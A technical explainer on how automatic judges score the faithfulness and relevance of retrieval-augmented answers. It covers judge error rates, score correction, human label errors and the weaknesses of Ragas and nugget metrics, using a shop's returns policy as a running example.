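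A faithfulness check also can't detect errors in the source, so an answer that repeats a wrong figure from the policy passes. A faithful answer can also mislead when the source is accurate but limited. For example, the local data in Perez's study of city neighbourhoods includes an estimate of how many people live in an area, which can be low even where the streets are busy with workers and visitors. An answer that repeats the estimate is faithful, but a reader who wants to know how busy the area is may draw the wrong conclusion.

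A more knowledgeable judge could recognise that the figure in the policy is wrong and reject the answer. That would help the customer, but it would be a false alarm in a faithfulness check, which only measures whether the policy supports the answer. The shop needs a separate check that the policy is correct.

### Whether a flawed check can still rank systems

A developer may not need accurate scores if the only question is which of two systems is more faithful. Suppose a system's true share of supported claims is $F$. The verifier wrongly rejects a supported claim with probability $a$ and wrongly accepts an unsupported one with probability $b$. The expected score is

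$$M = (1-a)F + b(1-F) = b + (1-a-b)F$$

If $a + b < 1$ and both error rates are the same for the two systems, the more faithful system has the higher expected score. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.3$, systems whose true scores are 0.9 and 0.8 would have expected scores of 0.84 and 0.78. The order is right, but the difference shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06, so the developer needs more test questions to detect it.

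This defence works reasonably well for two versions of the same system that write in a similar style. It fails when the verifier makes more mistakes on one system than on the other. Suppose the better system often uses negation, which raises the verifier's false-alarm rate on its answers from 0.1 to 0.2. Its expected score falls to 0.75, below the worse system's 0.78. Adding more test questions would only make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

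In Wanner and colleagues' results, the splitting method changed which model ranked higher. GPT-4's biographies scored higher than ChatGPT's with six of the seven methods, but with the seventh, the parser, ChatGPT led 36.8% to 35.6%. The scores for two sizes of another model, Vicuna, were closer, and only two of the seven methods ranked the larger one higher. All seven did after the researchers discarded claims that the original sentences didn't support. A developer can test a ranking by repeating it with a different splitter or judge.

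Padding is a more serious threat because it can raise a system's score whether or not the verifier makes mistakes. GPT-2's trivial biographies would have beaten Mistral's ordinary ones, and every verdict might still have been right. Padding is most likely when a developer trains a system to score well on the check or repeatedly picks the highest-scoring prompt.

Developers can also choose the wrong check. They often pick the one that agrees best with people's verdicts on whole answers, but Zhang and colleagues found that people tend to pass an answer if most of it is faithful. A check may therefore agree best because it is lenient in the same way. A check can also rank systems correctly but misjudge individual replies, which makes it unsuitable for a shop that wants to stop bad replies before customers see them.

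## How well faithfulness checks agree with people

Researchers measure how often a judge model errs by having people label a set of answers as faithful or unfaithful, then comparing the judge's verdicts with those labels. The false-alarm rate $a$ is the share of faithful answers that the judge marks unfaithful, and the false-pass rate $b$ is the share of unfaithful answers that it marks faithful. Both rates depend on the labels being correct, but people mislabel some answers and disagree about others.

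### The FACTS Grounding tests

Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark contains 1,719 prompts. Google publishes 860 and keeps 859 private so that developers can't tune their models to the whole test. For each prompt, human raters wrote a request about a document from the web, such as a medical study or a legal analysis. The documents average 2,500 tokens and run up to 32,000. Jacovi and colleagues left out tasks that need creativity, expert knowledge or mathematics. Each response passes or fails as a whole, and a model's score is the share of its responses that pass, averaged over several judges.

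Version 2, from December 2025, keeps the prompts but uses new judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and a slightly different judge prompt. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, chose them by testing several models and two prompts against human labels for 320 responses. The two chosen judges had macro-F1 scores of about 65 out of 100. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding faithful responses and one for finding unfaithful ones, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Accuracy would be misleading here, because a judge that accepted every response would be right 79% of the time, more often than either chosen judge (76% and 72%), yet its macro-F1 would be only 44.

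Cheng and colleagues publish precision and recall instead of counts, so all the counts in this table are derived. The published figures fit a test set of 252 faithful and 68 unfaithful responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a recall of 83.33%, so it accepted 210 of the faithful responses. Its precision was 85.71%, so it accepted 210/0.8571 = 245 responses, of which 35 were unfaithful.

| Judge | Prompt | Unfaithful responses passed, of 68 | Faithful responses rejected, of 252 | Macro-F1 |
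|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Version 2 | 35 | 42 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5 | Version 2 | 22 | 69 | 65.2 |
| GPT-5 | Version 1 | 49 | 18 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | Version 1 | 48 | 29 | 59.7 |

The chosen judges have almost the same macro-F1, but Gemini 2.5 Flash passed half of the bad responses and GPT-5 passed a third. GPT-5 was stricter mainly because of its prompt. With the old prompt, it passed about as many bad responses as GPT-4o, a much older model.

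The older judges also did worse on these responses than on those in version 1. Jacovi and colleagues reported macro-F1 scores of about 70 to 71 for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but with the version 1 prompt these models scored between 53 and 60 on the new test. The new responses may be harder. The original scores were probably also a little high, because the researchers chose the best of seven prompts for each judge using the same responses they used to calculate those scores.

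Error rates this large distort the final score. If a system's true share of faithful answers is $F$, its expected score is $b + (1-a-b)F$. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, $a$ is 42/252 = 0.167 and $b$ is 35/68 = 0.515. For GPT-5, they are 0.274 and 0.324. Suppose 80% of a system's answers are faithful:

$$\text{Gemini 2.5 Flash: } 0.515 + 0.318 \times 0.8 = 0.77 \qquad \text{GPT-5: } 0.324 + 0.402 \times 0.8 = 0.65$$

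Switching judges between two versions of the same system could change its score by 12 points even if its faithfulness stayed the same. Even a system that was always faithful would score only 83% with one judge and 73% with the other.

### Correcting the score

A developer who knows the error rates can reverse the calculation:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} - \text{false-pass rate}}{1 - \text{false-alarm rate} - \text{false-pass rate}}$$

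Suppose the shop uses GPT-5 as its judge, with the version 2 prompt, and the judge accepts 60% of the answers. If the error rates from Google's test apply, the true rate is

$$\frac{0.60 - 0.324}{1 - 0.274 - 0.324} = \frac{0.276}{0.402} = 0.69$$

This estimate is imprecise because the false-pass rate comes from only 68 responses. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.21 to 0.43, and putting those two values into the formula gives true rates of 76% and 57%. A worse judge makes the denominator smaller, which magnifies any error in the inputs.

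The error rates may not apply to the shop. They don't seem to apply even to every model on Google's leaderboard. If they did, a model with no faithful responses would still score about 42%, the average of the two false-pass rates. OpenAI's o3 scored only 36.2%, and o4-mini 29.3%. The benchmark also fails responses that don't address the request, but in version 1 this lowered scores by only 1 to 5 points. Since these models presumably gave some faithful responses, the judges probably caught their unfaithful ones more often than in the test.

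Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, found more direct evidence that error rates vary between systems. On one set of news summaries, GPT-4 Turbo overestimated the share of unsupported claims by 7.3 percentage points for small models and by 0.8 for large ones. A single correction for both groups would still make the small models look worse than they are. Godbole and Jia recommend checking a judge against human labels for each new kind of document and each new system. If the judge gives a probability, they suggest moving its pass threshold until its estimated error rate matches the labelled sample. For judges that only output yes or no, they found that adjusting the final rate can reduce the bias, with some caveats.

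ARES, the evaluation tool that trains small judges, builds the human labels into the estimate. It uses a method called prediction-powered inference. The judge scores a large number of answers, and people label a small sample that the judge also scores. For a simple average, the estimate is

$$\hat{F} = \bar{J}_{\text{large}} + \left(\bar{H}_{\text{small}} - \bar{J}_{\text{small}}\right)$$

where $\bar{J}$ is the judge's pass rate and $\bar{H}$ is the people's. Suppose the judge passes 77% of 2,000 of the shop's answers. Staff label another 200, picked at random, and pass 158 of them (79%), while the judge passes 150 (75%). The judge was 4 points too low on the sample, so the estimate for the system is 77 + 4 = 81%. Nobody has to assume that error rates from another test carry over, because the sample comes from the shop's own answers.

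The method also gives a confidence interval. If the large set has $N$ answers and the small one has $n$, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{var}(J)}{N} + \frac{\operatorname{var}(H-J)}{n}}$$

where $H$ and $J$ are 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The second term depends on how often the judge and the staff disagree. If they disagree on only 10 of the 200 answers, the 95% interval is about ±3.6 points, compared with ±5.6 points from the staff's labels alone. But if they disagree on 48, which is close to Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rate in Google's test, the interval widens to ±7 points. The shop would then do better to ignore the judge, or at least to give it less weight.

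Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested ARES on answers that people had labelled for attribution, using 200 human labels for each set. On chatbot replies about Wikipedia topics, the trained judge was right 62.5% of the time, but ARES estimated that 47.8% of the replies were faithful, close to the true figure of 45.8%. On news summaries, the judge was right 84% of the time, and ARES estimated that 83.5% were faithful, when the true figure was 85.9%. ARES corrects the estimate of the overall rate but not the judge's individual verdicts, so a company that used this judge to block unfaithful chatbot replies would still get three in eight decisions wrong.

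ARES needs about 150 human labels, according to tests with 25 to 400. GPT-4's labels worked less well than human ones. When nine artificial systems were ranked by relevance, sharing one set of 300 labels among them produced better rankings than labelling 150 answers from each system, with 78% fewer labels. Sharing is riskier for real systems because the judge may be harsher on one system's style, and a shared correction would leave that bias in place.

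### Results on other collections

The most common test for groundedness judges is LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 collections of claims that people have checked against documents. Snowflake, whose engineers work on TruLens, used 11,000 examples from LLM-AggreFact to compare TruLens's judge, running on GPT-4o, with a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck and the faithfulness judge in MLflow, an open-source machine learning toolkit.

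| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruLens | 0.783 | 0.852 | 0.808 | 0.536 |
| MiniCheck | 0.761 | 0.804 | 0.777 | 0.553 |
| MLflow | 0.669 | 0.890 | 0.755 | 0.416 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If $p_o$ is the share of items on which the judge and the people agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says yes, then

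$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In Google's test, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the labels on 76% of responses, but chance alone would have produced 65% agreement, so its kappa is only 0.31. GPT-5's kappa is 0.32. Scores on LLM-AggreFact are higher, perhaps because most of its items are single sentences instead of long responses.

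TruLens beat MiniCheck on precision, recall and F1, which Snowflake emphasises, but MiniCheck had the higher kappa. Rejecting unsupported claims is a large part of a faithfulness judge's job, and correct rejections count towards kappa but not towards the F1 score used here. Neither judge was clearly better, but the test does show that a specialised model with 7 billion parameters could match a prompted GPT-4o.

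Judges with similar scores can disagree about which claims are unsupported. Godbole and Jia compared the same version of MiniCheck with GPT-4 Turbo on LLM-AggreFact, which they divided into 14 sets. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a judge accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects, so guessing scores 50%. MiniCheck averaged 77.4% and GPT-4 Turbo 76.2%. But on 5 of the 14 sets, fewer than half of the claims flagged as unsupported by either judge were flagged by both.

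An all-or-nothing rule magnified the judges' errors here too. On summaries of media interviews, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the share of unsupported claims by up to 12.9 points for one system, and the share of unfaithful summaries by up to 29.8 points. The judges were somewhat better at comparing systems. When one system was significantly better than another according to people, no judge reported a significant difference in the opposite direction. But in 20% of pairs, MiniCheck was wrong about whether the difference was significant, and GPT-4 Turbo was wrong in 26%.

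Judges scored much lower on *FaithBench*. The best of the 12 it tested, GPT-4 Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 57.7%. But *FaithBench* deliberately used articles whose summaries had divided popular detectors, and several of those detectors were among the 12. When detectors disagree, some of them must be wrong, so the choice of articles partly explains the low scores. The results therefore show how judges perform on hard cases rather than in everyday use.

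*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) found that examples annotated by people help a lot with these hard cases. Its method, FaithJudge, shows the judge other summaries of the same article, with the errors that people marked in them. OpenAI's o3-mini reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% this way, compared with 68.8% for the best result without examples. A majority vote among several judges didn't improve on o3-mini alone. In question answering, the method raised balanced accuracy from 81.6% to 85.4%.

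To judge an answer about a document, FaithJudge needs other labelled answers about the same document. This is impractical for a search engine but feasible for a shop, where most customers ask about the same few pages. Staff could label several answers about the returns policy and put them in the judge's prompt, though they would have to do this again whenever the policy changed.

Newer judge models don't seem to have solved the problem. *Unjamming Deferrals* (November 2026) describes a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policy, which is close to the shop's situation. GPT-5.4 scored its answers for groundedness from 0 to 2, with three example verdicts in the prompt. The average scores were close, 1.667 from GPT-5.4 and 1.632 from people, but kappa was only 0.40, even using a version that gives partial credit for near misses. The judge and the people often gave different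 scores to the same answer, and the differences cancelled out in the averages. Kappa can also be low when nearly all the scores are high, because chance agreement is then high too. On whether the answers were correct, GPT-5.4 gave higher scores than people did, averaging 1.442 against 1.240, and kappa was 0.14.

### Whether judges favour their own answers

A team may well use the same model to write answers and judge them. In version 1 of Google's benchmark, judge models scored their own responses 3.23% higher on average than those of other models.

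Version 2 averages two judges instead of three. The four models with the highest grounding scores, three Gemini models and GPT-5, come from the same families as the judges. They score between 69.0% and 74.2%, and the next model, Claude 4.5 Opus, scores 62.1%. If judges favor their own family by about three points, that wouldn't explain the gap, but it could easily reorder models with closer scores.

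A judge may rate its own model's answers highly because it is biased or because they really are more faithful. Tamber and colleagues had three models judge each other's answers with the help of human examples, and none ranked itself first. Gemini 2.0 Flash found 31 unfaithful answers among its own and 29 among o3-mini's, while the other two judges ranked Gemini first. Three models are too few to rule out self-preference, but the result suggests that good examples may limit it. The shop can check for self-preference by having staff label some answers from its own model and some from another, then comparing the judge's false-pass rates on the two sets.

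### When the people are wrong

All these tests treat human labels as correct. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) could question this assumption because NIST's trained assessors and GPT-4o had judged the same sentences, which came from 45 sets of answers to 36 search queries. As in the 2025 contest, the assessors and GPT-4o decided whether the first passage each sentence cited gave it full, partial or no support.

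When the assessors worked alone, they and GPT-4o gave the same label 56% of the time. GPT-4o was more lenient, finding no support in 18% of cases, compared with 35% for the assessors. On another group of queries, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. Some of that rise may come from assessors noticing evidence they would have missed, and some from deferring to GPT-4o's label. Despite these disagreements, the assessors and GPT-4o ranked the systems similarly. The rank correlation was above 0.79, so they put roughly nine in ten pairs of systems in the same order.

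The researchers then had another person judge 537 of the disputed sentences from scratch. For sentences first judged by assessors who had worked alone, the new judge agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time, with the assessor 31%, and with neither the rest of the time. Some assessors had overlooked a statement in the middle of a passage, and others seemed to have relied on what they already knew. GPT-4o also made mistakes, such as treating police and security specialists as the same or ignoring the end of a sentence.

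This doesn't quite show that GPT-4o was the better judge. The new judge rated half of the disputed sentences fully supported, while the assessors had rated 47% of them unsupported and GPT-4o had rated about half partly supported. The three used the same written scale but seem to have drawn its boundaries in different places, and a lenient person will agree more often with a lenient model. When a second language model, Llama 3.1, judged the same sentences, it agreed with GPT-4o far more than with the assessors. Both models may have been right, or they may make the same mistakes. For the 2025 contest, Upadhyay and colleagues had the open model GPT-OSS 120B judge support alongside NIST's assessors.

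Standard test collections also contain wrong labels. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023) reviewed cases in which GPT-4 disagreed with AggreFact, an older collection included in LLM-AggreFact, and found that at least 6% of AggreFact's labels were wrong. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) found a similar rate in *Verifying the Verifiers*, using 1,749 examples from 14 collections. They ran four language models on every example and kept those where at least one model disagreed with the human label. Three automatic checks then removed cases in which the model's reasoning looked faulty, and two people read each of the remaining 344. They concluded that 117 had the wrong label, 159 were ambiguous, and the model was clearly wrong in only 68.

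After the data was cleaned, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's macro-F1 rose from 76.0 to 86.0 and OpenAI o1's rose from 72.7 to 85.4. MiniCheck's score rose less, from 73.4 to 81.2, and its rank fell from second to fifth among nine judges. Some of this shift may come from the cleaning method. The researchers looked for bad labels only where at least one of four general-purpose language models disagreed with the label, so wrong labels that all four accepted stayed in the data. The people reviewing the disputed labels also saw the model's reasoning before deciding. The researchers left those four models out of the comparison, but similar models could still benefit.

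### Judge error or unsettled definitions

Seo and colleagues' numbers allow a rough estimate of how much of the disagreement comes from judge errors. At least one of the four models disagreed with the label on about 40% of the examples, or roughly 700. About two-fifths of these (276) turned out to be mislabelled or ambiguous. The rest were mostly model errors, although for many of them the only evidence is an automatic check of the model's reasoning.

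Ambiguity was more common than mislabelling, and much of it came from questions that definitions of faithfulness leave open. One news claim called Manchester United the Red Devils, a nickname that a reader without outside knowledge might not connect with the club. Other examples involved rounding, such as 1,000 for 1,000.3, or a full name where the document gives only part of it. The true amount of ambiguity is probably higher, because the researchers had already discarded about 42% of the original examples, mainly statements that didn't make sense on their own.

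*FaithBench* gave its annotators labels for such cases. A "benign" addition isn't in the source but is supported by common knowledge or logic, while a "questionable" one may count as an error, depending on the reader. "Not counting public holidays", added to the shop's promise of a refund within 5 working days, might be either. Most of the 11 annotators were specialists in detecting hallucinations. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.75 on summaries that were either clearly consistent or clearly bad. It fell to 0.58 when they also had to separate out the questionable ones, with benign additions counted as consistent. Both figures were measured after the annotators discussed their differences. In the first round, agreement was sometimes no better than chance, because even specialists overlooked errors.

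FaithJudge's results follow the same pattern. It accepted 50 of 84 summaries whose worst fault was benign and 29 of 67 whose worst fault was questionable, roughly half of each group. Most of these verdicts can't fairly be called mistakes. But it also accepted 74 of the 396 summaries people had marked as clearly bad, and rejected 27 of the 203 that were clearly consistent. Unsettled definitions can explain few of those 101 errors, although Tamber and colleagues noticed some wrong labels in the data.

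A better model, a better prompt or labelled examples can reduce the judge's errors, but whoever will use the score has to decide how to treat ambiguous cases. Before the shop's staff label anything, they should agree on whether a remark about public holidays counts as supported, and put the same rule in the judge's prompt. Otherwise the false-alarm rate they measure will partly reflect how strict each member of staff is, and a correction based on that rate will carry those differences into the final score.

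## How answer relevance is scored automatically

In the best-known automatic check of relevance, from Ragas, a language model guesses the question from the answer. Developers can also have a judge model grade the answer directly, or count how many facts from a prepared list the answer contains.

### Guessing the question from the answer

Es and colleagues designed the guessing method, which works like this:

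1. A language model reads the answer, but not the question, and writes questions that the answer might be a reply to. The current software asks for three by default.
2. A program computes an embedding, or vector, for the real question and for each generated question.
3. The program calculates the cosine similarity between the real question's vector and each of the others, then averages the results.

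Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If $E_o$ is the vector of the real question, $E_{g_i}$ is the vector of generated question $i$, and $N$ is the number of generated questions, then

$$\text{answer relevance} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{E_{g_i} \cdot E_o}{\lVert E_{g_i}\rVert\,\lVert E_o\rVert}$$

Suppose the customer asks, "Can I get my money back for a jacket I bought in the sale?", and the system gives a good answer, "No. Sale items can be exchanged but not refunded." Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses made-up vectors with only two. The vector for the customer's question is (3, 4).

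| Generated question | Vector | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "Are sale items refundable?" | (5, 12) | 63/(13 × 5) = 0.97 |
| "Can I get a refund on a sale item?" | (4, 3) | 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96 |
| "What can I do with a sale item I don't want?" | (0, 1) | 4/(1 × 5) = 0.80 |

The answer's relevance score is the average, 0.91.

The Ragas documentation reports a score of 0.917 for the answer "The first superbowl was held on Jan 15, 1967" to the question "When was the first super bowl?" It is hard to see how the answer could be more relevant, so the missing 0.083 probably comes from small differences in wording between the real question and the generated ones, rather than from a fault in the answer. A score therefore means little until a developer knows what good and bad answers to similar questions usually score.

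### Where the guess misleads

According to the documentation, the method is based on the idea that if an answer correctly addresses a question, a reader could very probably reconstruct the question from the answer alone. The score also relies on the reverse, that if a reader can reconstruct the question, the answer must address it, and both assumptions can be wrong.

An answer can score well by restating the question without answering it. Suppose the system replies, "Whether you can get your money back for a jacket you bought in the sale depends on our returns policy." From this reply, a language model would probably generate something very close to the customer's question, so the reply should score near 1, although it doesn't say whether the customer can get a refund. Ragas gives 0 to answers it flags as noncommittal, but it might not flag this one.

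A false answer can score just as well. The question can also be reconstructed almost word for word from "Yes, you can get your money back for a jacket you bought in the sale." That is partly by design, but the false answer may even score higher than the good one, which mentions sale items in general but not a jacket. A developer who picks the prompt with the highest relevance score could end up with a system that repeats its customers' words back to them.

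A bare "No" has the opposite problem. It answers the customer's question, but it would also answer many others, so the language model can't infer which one was asked. Putting the question in the prompt, as Es and colleagues do in their faithfulness check, wouldn't help, because the model would just copy it.

The comparison can also give an irrelevant answer a high score even when the language model correctly guesses the question it answers. Suppose a customer asks, "How long do I have to return a coat?" and the system answers, "Refunds are paid to the original card within 5 working days of the return's arrival." The language model correctly generates "How long does a refund take?" That isn't what the customer asked, but both questions are about the timing of returns, so their embeddings are likely to be close.

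These problems follow from the formula, and their size depends on the embedding model. A developer can measure them by scoring a few replies like these.

Murugaraj and colleagues found a related problem when they compared Ragas with their own tool, RAGVUE. They used 100 artificial answers to yes-or-no questions, with five versions for each question: ideal, partial, unclear, off-topic and hallucinated. One question was whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. For an answer beginning "No, even though there is no strong supporting evidence", Ragas gave a relevance score of 0 and RAGVUE gave 0.40. The answer is poorly argued, but it does say no. The rule about noncommittal answers probably caused the Ragas score, since two questions would rarely have a cosine similarity of exactly 0.

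Across all 100 answers, Ragas' relevance scores correlated at 0.64 with RAGVUE's relevance scores and at 0.96 with its faithfulness scores. Perhaps the unsupported answers in this collection also tended to be hedged, and Ragas was detecting the hedging. The researchers didn't have people label the answers, so the comparison can't show which tool measures relevance better.

### Asking a judge for a grade

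A judge model that processes the question and the answer together can interpret a one-word answer like "No" and detect that a reply about refund times doesn't give the deadline for returning a coat. TruLens's judge scores answers from 0 to 3. RAGVUE's judge scores them from 0 to 1 and lists anything missing or off-topic, which is more useful to a developer than the number alone.

RAGVUE measures completeness separately. A judge breaks the question into the points it raises, and the score is the share of those points the answer covers. "Can I get my money back, and if not, can I exchange it?" raises two points, so "You can't get your money back" scores 1/2.

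*Judging the Judges* (2024) tested judge models with dummy answers, including "Yes", "Sure" and a copy of the question. Some judges marked many of these correct, even with correct answers to compare them against. One of these judges was Llama 2 70B, which agreed with people fairly well on ordinary answers. That model is long out of date, but the test is easy to repeat on a new judge.

### Counting the facts an answer should contain

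TREC's completeness score comes from a more laborious method, which checks an answer against a list of facts. NIST's assessors introduced this in 2003 for questions that asked for definitions, and called the facts "nuggets". Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, automated it with GPT-4o for the 2024 TREC contest for RAG systems:

1. GPT-4o reads documents related to the question and builds a list of up to 30 short facts, updating it as it reads.
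2. It labels each fact "vital" if a good answer must contain it and "okay" if it is useful but not essential. The program keeps the 20 most important.
3. It reads an answer and decides whether the answer conveys each nugget fully, partly or not at all.

The main score gives no credit for partly conveyed nuggets:

$$V_{\text{strict}} = \frac{\text{vital nuggets that the answer fully conveys}}{\text{all vital nuggets}}$$

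Suppose a customer asks, "Can I return the coat that arrived last week, and how long will the refund take?" The vital nuggets are that customers have 30 days from delivery to return an order and that the shop pays refunds within 5 working days of receiving the return. An "okay" nugget is that the money goes to the original card. The reply "Yes, you can return it within 30 days of delivery" scores 1/2.

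This score mostly measures completeness, but it also requires correctness. An answer that promises a refund for the sale jacket addresses the question but scores 0, because the vital nugget is that sale items can't be refunded. The score doesn't penalize unneeded content, so a system could do well by including the whole returns policy in every answer. TREC limits this by capping answers at 400 words.

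Even so, much of what a system writes may have no effect on its nugget score. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) describes a related contest for systems that write reports, in which assessors found a nugget in only 9,485 of the 24,399 sentences they checked. The other 61% could be helpful explanation or padding, and the nugget score would be the same either way.

For the 2025 RAG contest, Upadhyay and colleagues added a measure that is closer to relevance. They divided each question into parts and matched the nuggets to them. An answer covers a part if it fully conveys at least one of that part's nuggets. When assessors checked the answers, the best system covered 70% of the parts but conveyed only 39% of the nuggets the assessors considered vital.

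### How well nugget scores agree with assessors

Pradeep and colleagues compared rankings of 45 sets of answers using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. When assessors edited GPT-4o's nuggets and then checked the answers themselves, tau between their ranking and the fully automatic one was 0.887. When assessors wrote the nuggets from scratch, it was 0.727. Ignoring ties, the automatic method ordered about 94% of pairs the same way as the assessors in the first comparison and 86% in the second. Agreement was lower in the second comparison partly because it used 20 questions instead of 36. Assessors who start from GPT-4o's list may also come to judge answers more as GPT-4o does.

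The agreement was much weaker on individual questions. With edited nuggets, tau averaged only 0.49, and Pradeep and colleagues conclude that the automatic method isn't good enough for finding faults in particular answers. Tau rose to 0.66 when GPT-4o only had to match the edited nuggets to the answers. Editing a list took an assessor about an hour per question, and writing one from scratch took about two and a half. A shop whose customers keep asking the same few dozen questions could write the lists by hand and leave the matching to a model.

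The scores depend on which model or person does the matching. In 2024, GPT-4o was stricter than the assessors, marking 27% of the edited nuggets as fully conveyed by the answers, compared with the assessors' 36%. In 2025, GPT-4.1 was more lenient than the assessors. With the same nuggets, all 20 systems that were scored both ways did better with GPT-4.1, averaging 0.34 compared with 0.25 from the assessors. A developer who changes the judge model therefore has to score the old answers again before comparing them with new ones.

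A judge may also ignore the list if it conflicts with what the judge learned in training. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) gave judges reference answers with this kind of conflict, and the judges often ignored them despite instructions to use them. The experiment tested whole reference answers rather than nuggets, but a shop with an unusual rule should still check that its judge applies that rule.

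### What WikiEval and HotpotQA tested

The evidence for the Ragas formula comes mainly from WikiEval, which Es and colleagues built from 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022. ChatGPT wrote a question about each page and answered it from the page's introduction. It then wrote a second answer under instructions to make it incomplete. People chose the more relevant answer in each pair, and Ragas gave that answer the higher score in 78% of pairs. The equivalent figure for faithfulness was 95%.

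With 50 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the 78% runs from about 65% to 87%. Es and colleagues think relevance did worse because the differences between the answers were often very subtle. They also had ChatGPT judge the answers directly. It agreed with people on 52% of pairs when it scored each answer from 0 to 10, and on 40% when it chose between the two answers. Guessing would get 50%. These results were a good argument for the formula in 2023, but they no longer are because developers now have far better judges.

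WikiEval also mainly tests incompleteness. Some of the weaker answers may have been vague or invented too, though, because the published prompt for them doesn't include the Wikipedia page and the events happened after ChatGPT's training.

Snowflake tested TruLens's relevance judge on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. It treated each reference answer as relevant and made an equal number of irrelevant examples by shuffling the answers among the questions. The judge, running on GPT-4o, had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.66, which means it accepted less than 1% of the irrelevant answers but rejected about 34% of the relevant ones.

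The precision isn't very impressive, because a shuffled answer is usually about something else entirely, as if the customer had asked about the jacket and been told "Delivery is free on orders over £50." The recall is more surprising, because Snowflake calls answer relevance the most straightforward of the three measures in the RAG triad, yet its judge rejected a third of the answers that were supposed to be perfect. MLflow's judge had almost the same recall, 0.665. Snowflake doesn't explain the rejections. HotpotQA's reference answers are often just a name or a "yes", which a judge may mark down as too brief. TruLens's prompt also tells the judge to give 0 to answers that are "confidently FALSE", so it may have rejected some answers that it wrongly classed as false.

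Tests on ordinary answers can be uninformative because too few of the answers are bad. *ragR* reports three experiments with 30 questions each. In two of them, people gave every answer full marks for relevance, while the automatic scores averaged 0.950 and 0.883. A program that gave every answer a 1 would have matched people perfectly in those two experiments. In the third, its average error would have been 0.042, compared with 0.125 for the automatic scores.

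Correlations can also be misleading. Brabant (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, compared metrics from four libraries, including Ragas, with two people's ratings of one system's answers to 96 business questions. One metric correlated at nearly 0.7 with the ratings, even though it was designed to measure the search results rather than the answers. Brabant suspects that it was partly detecting which questions were easy. Easy questions tend to get better answers, so a metric that measured only difficulty would correlate with people's ratings, but it would give every system the same score. Brabant recommends using at least two systems, so that a developer can compare different answers to the same question. WikiEval's pairs allow this comparison.

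### Answers to a nearby question

A fluent answer to a slightly different question is a more realistic mistake than a shuffled answer, because a failed search often returns a passage similar to the right one. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built 134 examples of this kind. For each instruction, they used embeddings to find a closely related but different one. A weak model answered the original instruction and a stronger model or a person answered the related one, so the wrong answer often looked better. They then kept the pairs that ChatGPT usually got wrong and checked them by hand.

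GPT-4 chose the right answer in 64.2% of these pairs with a plain prompt, compared with 93.5% of more ordinary pairs. Adding rules, such as prioritizing whether the answer carries out the instruction, raised its accuracy on these pairs to 78.7%. Accuracy reached 85.4% when GPT-4 also wrote its own criteria and answer before judging.

The Ragas formula would probably struggle with these pairs, because the researchers picked instructions that were similar to each other. If a language model read the wrong answer and guessed the neighbouring instruction perfectly, the score would be the similarity between that instruction and the original, so the wrong answer could score high.

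*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a larger test of the same kind, called Focus, built from 495 prompts that people had sent to chatbots. A language model changed each prompt slightly to produce three off-target answers, and the judge has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. For example, one prompt asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and the off-target answers discuss how the bombings affected international relations, the environment and public opinion.

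| Judge | Score on Focus |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.5% |

The Skywork model is a reward model, trained on pairs of better and worse answers to give each answer a single score. It is much smaller than the general-purpose judges in the table. The training examples matter a lot. When Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on two collections of preferences, it scored 71.3% with one and 93.7% with the other.

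Newer judges probably do better than those in the table, though *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) still uses the test to compare judges. Some of the errors counted against judges may come from faulty test examples, because Malik and colleagues checked their method of producing wrong answers rather than every example.

A relevance judge usually has to score one answer with nothing to compare it with, which is harder than choosing between four. Malik and colleagues also had the general-purpose judges rate each answer separately from 1 to 10, and the judges often gave several answers to the same prompt the same rating. Ties should be even more common on TruLens's scale of 0 to 3. If a good answer and an answer to a similar but different question both get a 3, the developer won't see from the scores that one of them answered the wrong question.

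A shop can make its own version of this test from its policy. It can pair "How long do I have to return a coat?" with the sentence about refunds arriving within 5 working days, and "How long does a refund take?" with the sentence allowing returns within 30 days. Each sentence answers the other question, so a good relevance measure should give clearly higher scores when the shop swaps the sentences.

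## How the two scores should be combined

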